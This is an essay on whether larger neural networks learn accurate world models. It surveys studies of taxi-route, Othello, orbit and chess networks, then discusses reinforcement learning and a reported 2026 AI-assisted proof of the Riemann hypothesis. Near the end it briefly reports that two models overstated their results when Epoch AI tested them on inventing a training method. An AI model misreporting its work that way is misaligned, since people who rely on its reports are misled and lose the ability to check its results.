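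The compression test is strict, however. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if it gave any turn in them a probability below 1 percent after the other route. When they looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk network scored 100 percent instead of 50. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that the network was lost at half the intersections. The threshold is also a poor fit for networks trained on shortest routes, which may give a low probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way.

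Next, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that the random-walk network's directions implied. Their program kept every intersection in its real place, used real streets wherever a generated route followed them, and added a false street only when a route required one. The map it drew from 6,400 routes had flyovers across other streets and streets in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that heads east. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

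For the maps, starts and destinations were picked from the whole city rather than in proportion to real taxi traffic. That change alone reduced the share of valid routes from over 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent, depending on the network.

### Detours

A driver with an accurate map can recover from a wrong turn. Vafa's team tested this by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of valid routes for each probability of a detour at each turn:

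| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training set average about 40 tokens, so at a detour rate of 1 percent, roughly a third of rides would include a detour. About a third of all rides failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to cause a failure. When the researchers instead imposed the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the random-walk network's success rate fell to 93 percent with detours at 50 percent of turns and to 51 percent with detours at 75 percent.

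The detour test doesn't depend on a probability threshold, and it confirms the other tests' result that the networks trained on shortest routes could plan excellent routes without a usable map.

### Varied data and expert data

The network trained on aimless routes coped best because shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they tested copies of Othello-GPT trained on tournament games and on random games. The tournament copy scored 0 percent on compression and 27 percent on distinction recall, while the random copy scored 98 and 100. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the networks' moves with random legal ones, the tournament copy completed 5 percent of games without an illegal move and the random copy 97 percent. The random copy's results show that next-token prediction alone can produce a world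 model that works in unfamiliar situations, at least for a small world with exact rules.

The more varied training sets were also larger. The random walks contained 39 times as many tokens as the shortest routes, and the random Othello games outnumbered the tournament games by well over a hundred to one. But the routes with simulated traffic contained 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes, and the network trained on them did no better on detours. So quantity alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

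More training helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network on the random walks for six passes through the data, because its performance was still improving after one. It scored 65 percent on compression, compared with 50 percent in the 2024 study, and completed 85 percent of routes at a detour rate of 75 percent, compared with 74 percent. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but the original networks had probably not learned everything they could from their data.

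Teoh's team also trained their network to predict its own next internal state from the current state and the next token, in addition to predicting the next token. This rewards the network for summarising the whole route so far, which an ordinary transformer doesn't need to do because it can look back at earlier tokens. With the extra objective, compression rose to 71 percent and success with detours to 95 percent. The gain on ordinary language was much smaller. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on standard tests rose from 58.8 to 59.2 percent.

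Training a network to predict several tokens ahead also improved its handling of detours, but it can teach false shortcuts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show why in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A network that learns to predict two steps ahead learns that A leads to E. Since D also leads to E, training strengthens the link from A to D, although neither route includes that step. Zhong's team reduces the problem by also training the network to match its predicted internal states to the states it later reaches.

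### Learning a new task from a few examples

Detours test a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead test what a network carries over to a new task. They train it further on a few examples of that task and see how it generalises to other cases. If the network has learned the right world model, its inductive bias should favour answers that depend on the true state.

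The simplest world the researchers tested was a row of up to five positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares it to a row of lily pads, with a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it jumps between them. The network read only the calls. After training it to predict the next token, the researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 labelled sequences. A network that tracks the frog's position should then give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same lily pad. They repeated this with 100 different labellings. They tested a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary after every token. Both always predicted legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for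 telling different positions apart, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The errors tend to involve states that allow the same next moves. A frog on any of the three middle lily pads can make the same moves, and the transformer was more likely to confuse those positions than positions with different legal moves. The same happened in Othello with different boards that allow the same next moves. When a network that had learned to output the board got some squares wrong, its board often still allowed exactly the right moves. Next-token training rewards a network for predicting what can come next, and some facts about the state don't immediately affect that.

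But the networks had learned something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to judge which player has more discs. Its accuracy was 96 percent if it had first learned to predict Othello moves, and 75 percent if it started from random parameters.

### Orbits without gravity

The same study's best-known experiment concerns planets. Kepler's ellipses predicted their orbits very accurately, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs cannonballs and tides:

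F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa's team wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn something like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 small ranges and gave each range its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, using 20 billion tokens of data. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

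The researchers next trained this network to give the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the correct force at 1 percent of the moments as examples. Its arrows for the remaining moments had the wrong lengths and directions. They also trained it to give the size of the force in thousands of other systems. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's answers in five different samples of solar systems, with these results:

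| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five don't contain the distance. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the right information.

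These formulas show that the network's answers followed no single law. The network need not have contained five laws of gravity, because a program that must fit a short formula to erratic numbers will produce an odd one, and a different one each time.

Part of the test is also unfair to the network, because the size of the force depends on the planet's mass, which the orbit doesn't reveal. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same path around a sun that hardly moves. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. For our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. In the larger test, they gave the network two correct values for every orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly pull on each other, and got the formula m₁ / e^r.

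General language models have read about Newton's law many times, so the researchers ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments in each of five solar systems, and the size of the force at ten of those moments, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models' predictions for the other moments were mostly poor, even though one known force is enough to work out the rest. The masses don't change within a system, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is always the same. In the example they print, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), which makes the squared distance 728.3, and the force is 2.908 × 10^−5. Multiplying the two gives 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other moment gives the force there.

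The models failed to apply a law that they could almost certainly have stated. Vafa helped measure a similar failure in another study, where models defined concepts correctly and then gave wrong examples. But this is a weak test of the models' limits, because it covers five systems and requires hundreds of numbers in one answer. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether AI had made the leap from predictions to world models so far, not whether it ever could.

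### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford then investigated why the orbit network had failed. In *From Kepler to Newton* (ICML 2026), they got a transformer to represent Newton's force after making three changes.

The first problem was that the token for each of the 7,000 ranges started as random numbers inside the network, so nothing indicated that range 3,500 is next to range 3,501. Vafa's network had learned the order of the ranges only roughly. When Liu's team used a linear probe to read the coordinates from its tokens, R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it represents positions poorly.

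To find out whether scale would repair the map, the researchers trained small networks on simple waves. If V is the number of ranges and D the amount of training data, the part of the position that the probe could not recover was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

More data helps, but doubling the number of ranges requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The gains from more data also slowed in tests with 7,000 ranges and up to 100 million tokens. Giving each token a longer list of numbers hardly helped beyond a length of eight. Using fewer ranges helped much more, and the simplest remedy was to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

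Predicting numbers caused another problem because the network used its own slightly wrong output as the next input. The errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, their network predicted orbits better than one using tokens at every amount of data they tried.

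It still didn't learn Newton's law. With 100 past positions to look at, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited it to the two latest positions, the results reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is visible in the standard formula for a short time step Δt:

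next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions of a planet supply everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only those two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force, while one given a long stretch of the orbit can extend the curve. The two networks differ in much the same way as a simulator that includes gravity and Mitchell's orrery.

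The result suggests that design matters more than scale. In the conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, the researchers write that the key is a few simple assumptions that match the physical world, not more data or larger models. The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately, because it could average out the noise. Any amount of training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's here.

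None of the changes contains the law of gravity, so the result counts against the view that such knowledge has to be built in. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Their evidence also comes from linear probes, and they didn't repeat Vafa's test of whether a model can learn the force as a new task. Their simulation used the same sun throughout, so the pull on a planet depended only on its position.

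### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

A network may do well on random detours and still have gaps that a deliberate search would find. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such gaps in chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a network sound if the move it chooses is legal after *every* legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal move proves that a network is unsound.

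They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. The networks trained on the largest sets chose legal moves in at least 99.75 percent of ordinary test positions. The researchers then had adversaries play white against each network from 1,000 openings. On each turn, the most successful adversary picked, from all its legal moves, the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

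None of the networks was sound. With ordinary next-token training, the adversary forced an illegal move in 99.6 percent of games against the network trained on 500,000 random games, and in 97.2 percent against the one trained on 10 million. An opponent that played random legal moves drew illegal moves from the same two networks in 95 and 67 percent of games, respectively. More training data clearly helped, but even the network trained on 10 million games often made illegal moves.

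The network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed much safer, since the adversary succeeded in only about 39 percent of games. But when the games began with random moves instead of normal openings, its success rate rose to 67 percent after 20 random moves, 79 percent after 40 and 86 percent after 60. Balogh and Jelasity think the network looked sound because it steered games back to familiar positions.

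The chess results only partly match those from taxis and Othello. Weaknesses that didn't show in expert games again appeared in strange positions, but the network trained on 10 million random games did even worse against the adversary. Random play may help less in chess because it leads to far more kinds of position than a network can learn from that many games.

The study also gives some evidence that networks don't use the boards that probes find in them. Balogh and Jelasity chose moves to make the probe misread the Lichess network's board. About four in five of the illegal moves that the network then made were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so the network made them despite having the information to rule them out. Training networks to output the board as well as the next move made little difference. However, the researchers probed only the last layer, while the successful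 interventions on Othello-GPT changed earlier ones, so the chess networks may use a board representation that this study missed.

### Language models as simulators

The results are more encouraging when researchers start from a general language model and train it on what actions lead to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in five text environments, where an agent types an action such as "open the drawer" and reads what happens. They recorded tens of thousands of such exchanges and trained two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, to predict the environment's next response. The table gives the percentage of responses that matched exactly for the trained Qwen model and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model that received only instructions or three examples:

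| Environment | Claude, instructions only | Claude, three examples | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65 | 77 | 99.9 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 57 | 73 | 98.6 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 18 | 49 | 71 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 59 | 57 | 79 |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0 | 0 | 49 |

The scores understate Claude's accuracy, because exact matching counts a correct response as wrong if its wording differs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey of text world models, describes a shift from exact matching towards measures of consistency and usefulness.

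Li's team let an agent complete tasks inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. If the simulator had drifted from reality, the plan would fail. They divided the success rate of the replayed plans by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. For the Qwen simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.92 for text adventures, but only 0.67 for shopping, where a simulator can't predict which products a shop will list. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the shopping ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

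The benefit of scale depended on the environment. Models with 1.5 billion parameters captured most of the household, science and adventure environments, and about 20,000 recorded exchanges were enough. Shopping and software tools needed larger models. Accuracy rose until about 70,000 exchanges for shopping and was still rising at 160,000 for software tools.

The household simulator also worked for new layouts and new kinds of room. This tested generalisation, but it was an easier test than the taxi networks faced, because the simulator received a full description of each room at the start and only had to predict the effects of actions.

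Unfamiliar *behaviour* caused more trouble. A simulator trained only on GPT-4o's actions in the science environment had a ratio of only 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which often acted in ways that GPT-4o did not. When Li's team took the same amount of training data from four different agents, the ratio rose to 0.81. The average for all four agents that had contributed no data rose less, from 0.83 to 0.91. As with the random walks, data that included poor choices made the simulator more reliable.

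### From small networks to large ones

Most of the failures in these studies come from small networks that learned one kind of sequence. The networks didn't fail because they had too few parameters; the larger taxi network has about 150,000 for every street in Manhattan. The failures are therefore good counterexamples to a central claim in the argument for narrow scaling, that accurate prediction always produces an accurate world model.

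These results from small networks are much weaker evidence about what the largest language models have learned. The orbit network was trained only on orbits, so nothing in its training made force a more useful quantity than any other. Newton also knew how objects fall on Earth. A language model's training text contains Newton's law, maps of Manhattan and advice about detours. A large model can also write out intermediate steps or run a program, which none of the small networks could do.

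Believers in scaling can add that variety is what helped the taxi networks, and that no training set is more varied than pretraining text. But random walks can cover a city with 4,580 intersections, while 10 million random games didn't come close to covering chess, and most subjects people write about are less orderly than chess. Writers, like taxi drivers on the shortest route, also seldom record what would have happened if they had done something else.

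The few direct tests of general models found similar inconsistencies, though those models are now old. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clue sets that allowed the same arrangements, and asked after each set whether each of five further statements could be true. Its answers should always have matched within a pair, but they matched on all five statements in only 21 percent of pairs. The best of the eight models scored 53 percent. This test is also strict, because a single mismatch counts as failure. A model whose answers matched on 73 percent of statements would score about 21 percent.

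*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests models in eight languages and includes questions that require converting directions from one point of view to another. GPT-4o got between 21 and 52 percent of these right, depending on the language, while most of the open models scored zero in seven of the eight languages.

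## How much of the progress since 2024 is due to scale

The small networks that failed at navigating Manhattan and estimating gravity were trained only to predict sequences. Since 2024, developers have also trained the leading language models to reason in writing, rewarded them for correct answers and connected them to other software. In November 2026, one of these models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Whether such progress supports the case for scaling depends on which of these additions produced it.

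### What developers added to pretraining

| Addition | How it works | Kind of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | The model writes intermediate steps before it answers | Broad |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Training rewards attempts that pass an automatic check | Broad |
| Tools | The model runs programs or searches the web | Neither, because people built the tools |
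| Formal proof checkers | A program tests every step of a proof against fixed rules | Neither, because people wrote the rules |
| Teams of agents | Many copies of a model work on one problem | Broad for the extra computation, neither for a division of labour that people designed |

None of these is narrow scaling, because none adds parameters or pretraining text. Written-out reasoning is broad scaling only if the term covers computation used for answering as well as for learning. Sutton's essay supports including both, since he names search and learning as the two methods that benefit from more computation.

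Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns a network's occasional successes into regular ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models by having the network make 16 attempts at each problem. In the simplest case, a program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then calculates

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

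Training raises the probability of an attempt's tokens if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, none is better than the average, so the network learns nothing from the problem. A network that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Pretraining therefore has to produce a network that already succeeds occasionally.

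DeepSeek's January 2025 report separates the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning unusually clearly. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to an existing pretrained network. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent with no increase in the number of parameters. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same pretraining loss.

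Some of this gain comes from networks doing more reliably what they could already do. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave networks as many as several hundred attempts at each problem. Those trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the purely pretrained versions solved as many problems or more. A network that succeeds on 2 percent of its tries has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a small network for much longer and on more kinds of task, and it solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. Reinforcement learning can apparently add new abilities if it goes on long enough.

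According to Transformer, models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining on text, and reinforcement learning improves how they reason with it. This makes the two contributions hard to separate. R1-Zero gained 55 points from reinforcement learning, but a network with random parameters would have gained nothing from the same training. Pretraining loss has also been falling faster since early 2026, so pretraining and reinforcement learning probably both contributed to that year's results.

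Tools help most with work that ordinary software already does well. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7 percent on that year's AIME without tools and 99.5 percent when it could run programs.

Formal checkers turned out to be unnecessary in competition mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a companion system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their proofs in English and each scored 35, enough for gold. This counts against the view that a neural network needs a symbolic system to reason correctly, though a checker may have helped during training.

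In a 2025 Microsoft study of difficult cases from a medical journal, most of the diagnostic accuracy came from the underlying model. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 79 percent of the cases correctly by itself. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, had o3 play five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or objecting to the favoured diagnosis. It scored 80 percent while spending about 70 percent less on tests than o3 alone. At its most accurate setting, it scored 85.5 percent.

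The mathematical results that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026 depended even less on teams of agents. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that they came from an unreleased model, and Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the model tried. They estimate that the computation for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average, which is too little to pay for the teams of 10,000 agents used on earlier problems. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just searching for exceptions.

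Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. But OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell what tools the model used to find the rest. They also don't know how large the model is or how OpenAI trained it. The October results show that one general model can do a great deal without a guide or a team, but they don't show how much of that ability came from size.

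### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it in terms of chance. Suppose each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The expected number of primes up to a million would then be about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the difference for the numbers up to n doesn't grow much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

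On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

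His main example builds on the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's older method for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The method puts an upper limit on the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there are at most d points. If the polynomial is zero m times over at each point, as (x − 3)² is twice over at 3, there are at most d/m points.

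Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero several times over. Drawing on ideas from the simpler setting, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate this property with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each standing in for one repetition. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge has said he has little mastery of this part of number theory.

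In *No. 035*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know that much of the subject, but all of it is in the kind of text that models learn from in pretraining. AI also contributed to the starting point. Alpöge's timeline begins with one of OpenAI's results of October 6 and ends less than six weeks later, on November 16.

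Lean checked the proof. Its library, Mathlib, provided the formal statement of the hypothesis and more than two million lines of earlier mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and depends directly only on Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude also had to supply Lean proofs of any more advanced results they used.

The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They established that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately found that the proof's 175,187 files rely on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

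The contribution of computing power is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

### Human guidance, symbolic tools and Deep Blue

Two days later, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but he denied that it brings AGI any closer. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He also emphasises Lean and Mathlib, which he describes as special-purpose symbolic tools with no equivalent in a field like medicine. He expects little of the success to carry over to biology, business or robotics, and compares it to Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess by brute force but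 led to little else.

Marcus is probably right about the guidance in this case. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also considers this proof an exception among recent AI results, because it seems to have required its human guide's expertise. But the other results, which didn't require it, matter too. They include OpenAI's October results and a fast new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the algorithm in November, answering a question that had been open for decades. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

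Marcus's argument about symbolic tools doesn't distinguish finding a proof from checking it. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it doesn't come up with a chain of theta lifts. Its error messages may have helped Claude repair faulty steps, and hardly anyone would have believed the result without the Lean code. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's written description "reads like it was written by an insane person". Marcus can fairly count Claude and Lean together as a neurosymbolic system. But he had proposed that a system should use symbols to store its knowledge and to reason, and here the network and its guide supplied most of the knowledge and reasoning.

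The comparison with Deep Blue is even weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude, a general language model, for law, medicine and programming. Sutton drew the opposite lesson from the same match, because search later helped computers win at Go too. Marcus's claim is more plausible as a claim about the method, since a long search that relies on perfect checking may not work where such checking is impossible.

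Aaronson's title refers ironically to "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he complains about people who say that AI can't do something and, once it has, say that nobody ever doubted it. Marcus is vulnerable to this charge. In September 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). But Marcus also recalls predicting that year that verification-based methods would help more with mathematics than with other subjects, and so far they have.

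The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the result has wider consequences, because mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus also expects AI to do best where its work can be tested, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of the world that covers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, leaves open the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

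### A proof that people can't yet follow

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object on different grounds. They argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can share, follow and learn from. It should give readers their own reasons to believe the result, so they don't have to trust somebody else. A Lean proof that nobody can read gives mathematicians certainty without those reasons. It resembles the domino computer in Gupta and Pruthi's example, where an observer can verify every step and still not know why the last domino stays up.

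This is a good description of where mathematicians stood in late November, but it is about *their* understanding and leaves open whether Claude had any. Alpöge expected Claude's choice of length for the chain of theta lifts to astonish other mathematicians, which is some evidence of understanding, although the idea of using such a chain grew out of his joint work with Claude. The proof's enormous length is poor evidence about what Claude understood, because Alpöge said he had deliberately made the written version long, at about 60,000 pages, and expected most of it to be unnecessary. Marcus cited 250,000 pages as a sign that the proof was hardly elegant, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke.

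People may still come to understand the proof. By November 22, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to it, though the guide leaves thirteen of its assumptions unproved. A shorter version of the Lean proof followed three days later. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to Torres.

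### Whether success depends on checking

Marcus's prediction about other fields depends on what counts as a check. Lean can decide whether a formal proof is valid. A physics calculation usually has no formal proof, but it has a correct answer that experts can compare with their own. Doctors may learn the correct diagnosis only after further tests. People may never agree on what the right business plan was.

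In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Several correct answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The model had no formal proof to certify its steps. But the problems were well defined and had one final answer, much like those used in reinforcement learning, and they didn't test the ability to judge which calculations are worth doing.

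Microsoft's results challenge Marcus more directly, because medicine was his example of a field without the resources that mathematics has. In a study published in Science the same month, MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. The study is strong evidence of performance outside mathematics but weaker evidence about medical practice, where patients can hide symptoms or have problems that nobody has written down.

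The research group Epoch AI found the opposite in a task that a computer can check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Anyone can test such a method by training a network with it and measuring the result. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew about the human method.

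The two models' reports also overstated their results. This matters less in Lean, where a proof containing a false claim fails to compile, than where checking is slow and people have to rely on the model's report.

These studies don't fit the claim that AI succeeds only where its work can be checked, at least if "checked" means formally proved. They also show that a reliable check doesn't guarantee success. The cost of the check may explain some of the difference. A program can compare a million mathematics answers with the correct ones for very little money, but a million tests of a training method would cost $10 million at $10 each. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, so progress should be fastest where judging each one costs little. Driverless cars seem to fit this explanation too, since they meet ordinary traffic every day but closed freeways only rarely.

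### What researchers expect

The largest survey on the question predates nearly all of these results. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the answers of 475 respondents, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may have taken "current approaches" to mean only larger pretrained networks, or to include reinforcement learning, which was already in use.

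Several people who helped build today's models also expect to need something new. Sutskever said in 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research, but he added "just with big computers", so he still expected computation to matter. Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent, which is more optimistic than the survey and close to the odds Alexander gave in 2022. Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

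Forecasts about mathematics have been much too cautious. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. OpenAI had solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. Even so, according to Williams, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave only a 10 percent chance that one more would be solved by the end of 2026.

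These misses are a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will fail at some well-defined problem. They are less relevant to Sutskever's doubts about how well models generalise and how reliable they are. A proof that passes every check doesn't show how many attempts failed before it.
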